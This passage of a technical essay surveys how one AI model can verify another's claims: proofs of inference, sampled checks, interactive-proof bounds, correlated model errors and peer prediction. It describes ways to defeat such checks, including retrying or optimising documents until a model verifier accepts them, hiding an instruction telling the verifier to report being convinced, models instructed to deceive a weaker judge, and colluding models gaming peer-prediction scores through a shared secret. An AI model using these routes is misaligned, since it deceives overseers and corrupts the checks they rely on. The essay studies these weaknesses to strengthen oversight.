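Sable is meant for models whose weights are already public. Solberg estimates that a company with secret weights would leak them after about 20,000 Sable proofs. FlashProve hides the weights but not the model's architecture, and Anthropic warns that the time it takes to produce a proof might reveal something about the weights. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the next token after a text, while a Sable proof covers every token of a reply.

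FlashProve includes a Lean proof that its protocol is sound and a slow checker written in Lean. The fast checker, which most people would use, has no such proof, though the two checkers agreed on every test. As with Lean's own kernel, B's confidence depends on the program B actually runs.

Both systems also work with a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because floating-point arithmetic can give slightly different results from run to run. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same next token as the original at 86.3 per cent of positions. The whole-number versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests. So the rounding does little harm to the answers, but the company has to serve the whole-number version if it wants to prove what it sent.

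### Cheaper checks

A company can save time by proving only a random sample of the computation. *FlashProve-Next*, by the independent researcher Song (2026), describes a way to do this for models running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. If at least half of the computation is wrong, each sampled piece misses the fault with probability at most 1/2, and 105 pieces all miss it with probability at most 2^-105. Even if the company makes 2^64 attempts, its chance of passing once is below one in a trillion. But this guarantee doesn't cover a company that skips just under half of the work or replaces just under half of the tokens. Lowering the threshold from half to a tenth takes more than six times as many samples. One full proof, for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds.

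Other methods compare statistical fingerprints of the computation. Song notes that these generally work only if the verifier has the weights, the full prompt and the random seed, which a customer of a closed model never has.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (Pal, Zahran and colleagues, 2026) describes how a customer can check that a company ran the right model. The customer encrypts the prompt so that the company can still run a model on it, and hides three extra tokens at random positions. The model processes these tokens separately from the rest of the prompt. The customer then compares the output at those positions with a stored record of what the right model produces. In tests, honest runs differed by at most 11 on the researchers' scale, while one further training step produced a difference of at least 471.

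In a prompt of 100 tokens, the company has one chance in 176,851 of guessing all three positions. It does better by skipping some of the tokens. If it processes a random half, it passes about one time in eight, and if it skips only one token, it passes 97 per cent of the time but saves almost no computation. On Llama-2-7B, a variant of the method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge system the researchers compared it with. That comparison dates from February 2026, when they estimated that zero-knowledge proofs took thousands of times as much computation as ordinary inference. FlashProve has since narrowed the gap. The method also assumes that the weights are public and that the customer already pays for encrypted inference.

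### Proofs about scores and training data

A might tell B that a reward model, the kind of model developers use to score answers during training, gave A's answer a high score. *VRMaaS* (Liao, Xi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that proves these scores for models with one to eight billion parameters. Producing a proof took 50 to 206 seconds, and checking it took two to five.

They also found that a proof of the computation alone isn't enough, because a company could change the details attached to a score, such as which request it belonged to, without invalidating the proof. Their system ties the proof to the request, the model and the settings. But it starts from numbers that another program has derived from the text, so B has to check or trust that step separately. Liao and colleagues say they do not prove that the reward model is "well trained, unbiased, or aligned".

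B may also need to check where A's knowledge came from. *ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) gives the example of a doctor who asks how long a hospital's breast cancer patients live. The answer should come from a model trained on that hospital's records, not on general text from the web. ZKPROV proves that an answer came from a model tied to an authorised set of data, without revealing the data or the weights. It relies on signed information about the data instead of proving each step of training, which would take far more computation.

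Proofs of the training itself are getting faster too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports times for a single 512-token test on models of different sizes. The proving time rose only from 16 to 131 seconds when the number of parameters rose 104-fold, to 13 billion. Committing to the weights took about two minutes more for every billion parameters.

With a ZKPROV proof, B still has to trust whoever signed the data. B also can't conclude that A knows what the data contain, because a model may train on a million records and remember few of them. If the model first learned from the web, its answer about survival may come from there. B has to ask about the records to find out whether A can recall them.

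### The right computation can give a wrong answer

A proof of inference shows which computation the company carried out or could have carried out, but not that the output is true. If a model falsely claims that Augustus was the first Roman emperor to wear a beard, the company can prove that the model wrote this answer as easily as it can prove that it wrote a correct one. Soundness is as strict as in any other interactive proof, but it applies only to the claim that these weights give this output.

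The weights might not belong to a good model. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (2026) explains that the verifier accepts whenever some weights match the commitment and produce the output. B therefore needs separate evidence that the commitment belongs to a tested model. If an evaluator publishes test results with proofs for the same commitment, B can at least connect A's answer to that model's record.

### Proving that a document convinced a model

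Some claims rest on arguments too long for B to check, and a random sample of the steps will probably miss a single error. One proposal from an online discussion is to have M, a model that B trusts, read the whole argument. A then sends B a proof that M reported being convinced after reading it. A could keep parts of the argument secret from B. According to UA.News' *Anthropic develops FlashProve to verify AI responses*, FlashProve's developers have suggested that a company could similarly prove that a particular model had approved its business plan or checked its software for security flaws.

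The proof of inference would show B that M gives this verdict on this input, so A could not have invented the verdict, edited it or obtained it from a weaker model. But M's verdict could still be wrong. Haiku accepted more than half of Sonnet's wrong answers on GPQA Diamond, and a proof of inference for each of those verdicts would have been valid.

The greater danger is that A can choose which verdict to prove. Retries weaken any fallible check, and B can't count them because the proof contains no record of failed attempts. If each version of an unsound document has an independent 5 per cent chance of passing M's check, and A tries 100 versions in private, there is a 99.4 per cent chance that at least one will pass. If A has M's weights, it can also optimise the text directly to pass the check.

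B can make this harder by having A commit to the document before B picks the model at random from a large group of models. A would then need a document that misleads most of them. B could also ask M's operator how many versions A submitted, but B would have to trust the operator, and the answer wouldn't help if A can run M on its own.

The proof must also cover M's whole input, including any instructions that came before the document, so that B knows exactly what M read. If A keeps a passage secret, B can't tell whether it contains evidence or an instruction for M to answer that it is convinced. A secret passage is acceptable only if B has some other assurance about its contents, such as a signature from the laboratory that produced the data.

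Current systems can't do this for a book. Sable's longest proof covered 16,384 tokens, or roughly 30 pages, and took 398 seconds. A could split a longer document into parts and have M judge each one, but M might then miss a contradiction between page 20 and page 700.

If B can see the document and run M, it doesn't need a proof, because it can give M the document and read the verdict. Based on the GPU time FlashProve reports, one proof takes as much GPU time as running M on the document 72 to 94 times. The proof is worth the extra computation if hundreds of models need the same verdict, or if B isn't allowed to see the document.

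## When a model is able to check another's claim

Suppose 60 per cent of A's claims are true, and B accepts 90 per cent of the true ones and 20 per cent of the false ones. Out of 100 claims, B accepts 54 true ones and 8 false ones, so an accepted claim is true with probability

0.54/(0.54 + 0.08) ≈ 0.87.

If B accepts true and false claims at the same rate, an accepted claim is true with probability 0.60, the same as before B asked anything. The probability that an accepted claim is true also depends on how often A is right. If only 10 per cent of A's claims are true, the first verifier accepts 9 true claims and 18 false ones out of 100, so two thirds of the claims it accepts are false.

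In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc report both acceptance rates for pairs of language models. As before, an answer doesn't count as accepted if the prover changed it. The last column of the table is for a hypothetical prover that is right 60 per cent of the time, so that the verifiers can be compared.

| Prover and verifier | Questions | True answers accepted | False answers accepted | Chance that an accepted answer is true |
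|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 54% | 4% | 0.95 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 67% | 15% | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Humanity's Last Exam | 73% | 37% | 0.75 |
| Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | Humanity's Last Exam | 25% | 32% | 0.54 |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence on the first set of questions and no evidence on the harder one. Its rates also vary between runs on the same questions. The rates of 84 and 52 per cent in the main results of *Trust but Verify* would give 0.71 instead of 0.87.

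### What the verifier must know about its checks

These rates are averages for provers that behaved in a particular way. The theory in *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* covers every prover, but the verifier must know more about its own checks. The verifier in the paper is a person with limited attention. In the main example, a language model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement, such as that two sessions with the same speaker don't overlap, then picks one at random and compares the entries with the original records. If the list has J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, a correct check has at least a 1/J chance of exposing the conflict.

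Let q be the highest probability that a false claim passes a check done correctly, and c the lowest probability that the verifier does the check correctly. A false claim then passes a real check with probability at most

r = 1 − c(1 − q).

The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by r after every pass. It accepts when the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the error it will tolerate, and rejects at the first failure or when it runs out of rounds. The chance that it accepts a false claim is at most δ. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £1 and never gets a favourable bet has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20.

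A true claim can fail too, because the prover may give an inadequate answer or the verifier may make a mistake. If the prover answers adequately with probability at least a in every round, a true claim passes n rounds with probability at least (a × c)^n. Adding rounds therefore makes B less likely to accept a false claim, but also raises the risk of rejecting a true one. In one of the paper's numerical examples, q is 0.2 and the verifier's reliability starts at 98.5 per cent and drops by 0.1 percentage points each round. The verifier must accept at most 10 per cent of false claims and at least 80 per cent of true ones. The bounds guarantee this for reviews of 2 to 11 rounds, but not for shorter or longer ones.

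For some claims, no number of passes keeps δ low while still reliably accepting true claims. With 100 requirements and a verifier that does 90 per cent of its checks correctly, bringing δ down to 5 per cent takes 332 passes, and by then the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim is practically zero. The organiser would do better to go through the whole list twice, which takes 200 checks and misses a single conflict at most 1 per cent of the time. Random checks save work only if a false claim would fail a large share of them.

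Freivalds' test lets B check A's multiplication of two large tables of numbers with much less work than redoing it. B multiplies both sides of A's equation by the same random column of 0s and 1s and checks that the results match. A false product fails each test with probability at least one half. Zhang and his co-authors compare five of these tests with one direct multiplication, assuming that a person has the same total effort available for either. They guarantee that the five tests accept a false product at most 3.3 per cent of the time, and the direct multiplication at most 6.2 per cent, so only the tests are guaranteed to meet a 5 per cent target. If they halve the assumed difficulty of the direct multiplication, it meets the target too.

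### Rounds that share a blind spot

Suppose each round of questioning misses an error with probability 0.3. Five independent rounds all miss it with probability 0.3^5, or about 0.002. But if all five depend on the same piece of knowledge, which B lacks 30 per cent of the time, they all miss it with probability 0.3. Even a small blind spot limits how much repetition helps. If B can never detect 10 per cent of A's errors and misses each of the others 22 per cent of the time, its average miss rate per round is still about 30 per cent, but about 10 per cent of the errors get through whether B runs five rounds or fifty.

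Zhang and Sedoc (2025), in *Human-LLM Deliberation as an Interactive Zero-knowledge Proof Protocol*, gave the name "Effective Verifier" to a user who checks and challenges a model's claims. They proved that their dialogue was an interactive proof and that it could be extended to zero knowledge. The 2026 version drops that paper's assumptions of an ideal verifier and independent rounds, replacing independence with a condition on each round. It uses the fact that

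Pr[pass both rounds] = Pr[pass round 1] × Pr[pass round 2, given a pass in round 1].

If each factor on the right is at most r, their product is at most r², whether or not the rounds are independent. But the limit r must hold after every possible conversation. With a shared blind spot, the first factor is 0.3 but the second is 1, because a B that missed the error once will miss it again. No r below 1 then holds for both rounds, so passing them provides no evidence under this limit.

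The new theorems are therefore valid for dependent rounds but don't help a verifier that keeps making the same mistake. B would have to show that it has a fair chance of catching an error it has already missed four times, which it can't do with an average miss rate from past tests. The 2026 version also claims less about secrecy. Stopping early preserves zero knowledge if the full dialogue has it, but Zhang and his co-authors don't show that any conversation with a language model is zero-knowledge.

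### Replacing the person with a model

The two error bounds apply to any verifier, human or not, if someone can justify its values of q and c. If B uses a random number generator to make its choice and a program to compare the schedule with the records, c is close to 1 and q follows from the length of the list. If B instead challenges whichever sub-claim looks weakest, nobody knows either value. B can still do this in half of the rounds, chosen at random, and draw from the list in the rest, but it then needs about twice as many rounds for the same guarantee.

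The part of the theory about effort, expertise and tiredness doesn't carry over to language models. It uses an illustrative formula for how people's reliability falls as a check gets harder, which the researchers haven't tested even on people. But c must still hold against every prover, including one that supplies accurate records in a confusing form. For B, a confusing form would include wording chosen to confuse language models in particular.

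Zhang and his co-authors also tested how well a model verifier resists deliberate deception, without the random checks or the evidence score. They gave Sonnet the right answers to the 198 GPQA Diamond questions and told it to defend a wrong answer to each. Haiku, the verifier, accepted 12 of these defences. When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and asked it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, a difference that could be due to chance.

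These rates, 6 and 9 per cent, are lower than the 15 per cent of Sonnet's honest mistakes that Haiku accepted. This may be because Sonnet had to defend a wrong answer to every question, including many that Haiku could have answered itself, whereas its honest mistakes were mostly on questions hard for both models. If so, B is more likely to be misled by errors it shares with A than by clumsy lies. Two sets of instructions are a narrow test of deception, though, and a prover trained to fool Haiku would probably succeed more often.

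### Checking a learned rule with less data

For some claims about machine learning, theorists can work out how much information B needs. Suppose A has learned a rule from data, such as one for predicting which patients have a disease, and claims that hardly any rule of the same type does better. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, study how B can check this. They call the task PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct", a standard definition of successful learning. B can draw its own random examples, and with high probability it must avoid accepting, from any prover, a rule that fails the condition

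error of the rule ≤ lowest error of any rule of this type + ε.

If A is honest, B must also end up with a rule that meets the condition. The aim is for B to use fewer examples than it would need to learn a rule itself.

B can easily check A's rule if B already knows that some rule of this type is almost perfect. B tries A's rule on random examples and counts the mistakes, and a modest number of examples is enough however many possible rules there are. Without that knowledge, B can still find out that A's rule is wrong 15 per cent of the time, but not whether another rule would do much better. To show that 15 per cent is a good result, A has to convince B that every other rule also makes many mistakes.

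A can do this for rules with a cut-off, such as "everyone above a certain age has the disease". Suppose 10 per cent of all patients are under 40 and have it, and another 10 per cent are over 60 and don't. A cut-off below 40 gets the whole second group wrong, and any higher cut-off gets the whole first group wrong, so every cut-off has an error of at least 10 per cent. A tells B what the two groups are, and B estimates their sizes from random examples.

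Verifying a rule takes fewer examples than learning it when the rule has many cut-offs, such as a separate one for each of d hospitals. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to d. B can verify one with roughly √d examples, because it can test A's percentages for all d pairs of groups at once. With 10,000 hospitals, that is about 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The guarantee is weaker, because the rule B accepts may make up to twice as many mistakes as the best one, plus ε. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that learning a rule to this lower standard would still take almost d examples, so the reduction comes from A's help.

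They also construct a type of rule for which A's help saves B almost no examples. Every item's correct label is 1, but each available rule labels exactly half of the items 0, so the best rule puts its 0s on the items that come up least often. To check A's choice, B has to find out which items are rare, and this takes about as many examples as learning the rule, up to a logarithmic factor, however much A knows. Mutreja and Shafer (2022), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, later proved a general lower bound that also grows with √d, so the saving for cut-offs is about as large as possible.

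Sometimes the advantage of checking over learning is that B can use a simpler kind of data, rather than less of it. For a broad class of rules that includes decision trees, learning seems to require choosing items and looking up their labels, but B may have only randomly drawn items with their labels. B can ask A to look up the labels of chosen items and include some whose labels B already has, so that A risks being caught if it invents labels. In all of these cases, B needs its own examples from the population that the claim is about, because it can't check the claim using only what A sends.

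### Mistakes that models have in common

Language models often make the same mistakes, so one model checking another is likely to have some of the blind spots that matter most. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Two good models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

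similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two models each answer 90 per cent of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, they agree on about 81 per cent. If they instead agree on 90 per cent, their similarity score is about 0.46. The full measure, called CAPA, also uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

Nine models then judged written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71 per cent of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Llama had scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen's 41. Part of the correlation arises because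 the more similar models were often more accurate. With accuracy held constant, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even across developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend in other data. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. These comparisons used models from early 2025 or earlier, but later work suggests that the problem remains.

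*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested how shared errors affect a majority vote. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting gave no way to tell which one. If 15 models were each right only 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, the majority would be right about 95 per cent of the time.

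Results from forecasting are similar but harder to interpret. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who thought an event unlikely is wrong in the same direction when it happens. The human figure also comes from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough.

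Shared mistakes reduce the value of B's agreement. Suppose A and B are each right on 80 per cent of four-option questions, and B accepts A's answer when it matches B's own. If their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an accepted answer is right 98 per cent of the time. If B instead makes the same mistake as A on 60 per cent of the questions A gets wrong, and answers the other 40 per cent correctly, the figure falls to 86 per cent, even though B's overall accuracy is unchanged. It therefore makes sense to choose a verifier for A by checking how the candidates did on questions A got wrong.

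### Recognising an answer one couldn't produce

B can sometimes check an answer that it could not have found. Researchers call this the generation-verification gap, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. Certificates, such as the factors of a number, rely on the computational gap. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and recognizing it in a list.

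*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) tested the computational gap between checking an answer and producing one, using routes that visit every node of a graph once and return to the start. The researchers trained language models to score correct routes higher than incorrect ones, with each score based on the model's own probability of writing that route. The models learned to recognise correct routes accurately but couldn't generate them. The paper also proves that learning to check in this way doesn't require learning to produce. B can therefore usefully check A's work without being able to do it.

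The gap depends on the claim as well as the models. If A claims that a graph has no such route, nobody knows a kind of short certificate that would always work, and B would be recognising a pattern instead of checking a proof. Long arguments can also contain an error that neither party can locate, as in obfuscated arguments, a known problem for debate.

The gap gives B less protection when it checks facts. A model that couldn't have named the first Roman emperor with a beard may recognise the right name when it sees it. But that recognition comes from its training data, and if the data contain a common misconception, B may accept the wrong name just as readily. A model can learn a general method for checking routes, but to check facts it needs to have retained something about each one.

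### Scoring an answer by what it predicts

Peer prediction tries to do without a competent verifier. Economists developed it to reward people for honest reports when nobody can check the truth, for example about the quality of a product. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, applied it to language models. Several models answer the same question. Another model, which they call the expert, estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first without any help and then after reading A's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants. A's score is

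ln Pr[other answer, given A's answer] − ln Pr[other answer].

If A's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20 to 50 per cent, A scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10 per cent, A scores −0.69. All the participants take turns in both roles, and A's final score is an average over the other participants and the experts. An honest, informative answer should help to predict what others will say about the world because it contains information about the world. The expert can also receive a reward for accurate probabilities, so that it has no reason to invent them.

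The main theorem assumes that all the models start from the same beliefs about how answers are related. Honest answers are then an equilibrium, which means that no model can raise its expected score by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium pays any model more. Qiu and his co-authors consider the assumption of identical beliefs unrealistic, and they prove a second theorem without it. The theorem requires the number of participants, and also the number of experts, to be at least

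(16K/ε) × ln(K/ε + N/δ).

K measures how strongly the answers depend on one another and how much the models' beliefs differ. N is the number of possible answers, ε is the most that a model could gain by lying, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With K = 1, N = 4, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 720 participants and 720 experts. The experiments mostly used four participants and one expert, so the guarantee doesn't explain any success they had.

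### Results with weak experts

In the main training experiment, the researchers first lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer those with high peer prediction scores over those with low ones. The questions came from a set of 37,079 covering 85 subjects, and the training never used the correct answers. This second round of training restored most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as Llama. Training on an ordinary judge's verdicts worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

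The researchers also told some copies of a model to deceive and others to be honest, then tested whether the scores could tell them apart. An ordinary judge did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the expert's size, and the researchers report that it worked better as the difference grew. They suggest this is because a weak expert can't predict the answers alone and depends more on what it reads, so misleading text worsens its predictions more noticeably.

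The detailed results are less regular than this. Across 36 combinations of expert and participant, the share of questions on which an honest model scored higher than a deceptive copy of itself ranged from 44 to 81 per cent. The highest share came from an expert with seven billion parameters and participants with 1.5 billion, which is the opposite of the claimed pattern. The lowest came from a three-billion-parameter expert and seven-billion-parameter participants, where the deceptive copy usually won. Peer prediction was also a weak guide to whether a single answer was correct. Its correlation with correctness was 0.19 with the best expert and −0.16 with the largest, while an ordinary judge the size of the largest expert reached 0.24.

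The correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy varied greatly by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Peer prediction therefore seems to work best where B needs it least, since B can often use a program to check mathematics.

### Collusion and honest mistakes

The theorems are about one model lying alone and, as Qiu and colleagues say, don't cover collusion. In one test with four copies of Llama and a seven-billion-parameter expert, honesty scored higher than deception when one copy was deceptive, but lower when two or three were. A smaller expert did better. When three of the four copies were deceptive, its scores were mixed, but on the whole each copy would still have scored higher by switching to honesty. The deceptive copies in these tests shared the same instructions but weren't trying to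 coordinate their answers.

Colluding models could score much higher if they shared a secret. Suppose a question has two answers that the expert considers equally likely. If honest models agree on the answer 80 per cent of the time, each scores 0.19 on average. Two dishonest models could agree in advance to derive their answer from the number of letters in the question. If the expert learns that their answers always match but doesn't know the rule, each scores ln 2, or 0.69, even though neither answer contains any information about the truth. The first theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that each model has only its own private belief to work from. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) notes that honesty is one of many equilibria in the original 2005 method, and that models can score at least as well in uninformative ones.

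Shared mistakes can make a correct model score worse than mistaken ones, even if every model is honest. Suppose three of four participants believe the same common misconception and the fourth knows the right answer. The expert starts with 25 per cent on each of four options. After reading an answer, it raises that option to 70 per cent and lowers each of the others to 10 per cent. The three mistaken models then score 0.38 each on average, and the correct model scores −0.92.

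Qiu and his co-authors reply that a well-informed answer can help the expert predict other models' mistakes, just as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong. This is plausible for a worked solution, because the reasoning may show where mistakes are likely, but a bare fact gives the expert no such help. Qiu and his co-authors also tested participants from different model families, and groups with equal numbers of honest and deceptive models, and the scores could still be used to distinguish honest models from deceptive ones. That is good evidence that peer prediction does more than reward agreement with the majority, but it doesn't cover honest models that have learned the same falsehood.

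Even where the theorem applies, it only gives A a reason to report what it believes, which may be false. B also needs a third model that makes different mistakes from A and answers without seeing A's answer. The scores only rank the participants, so to accept or reject a particular answer, B has to set a minimum score using questions whose answers it already has.
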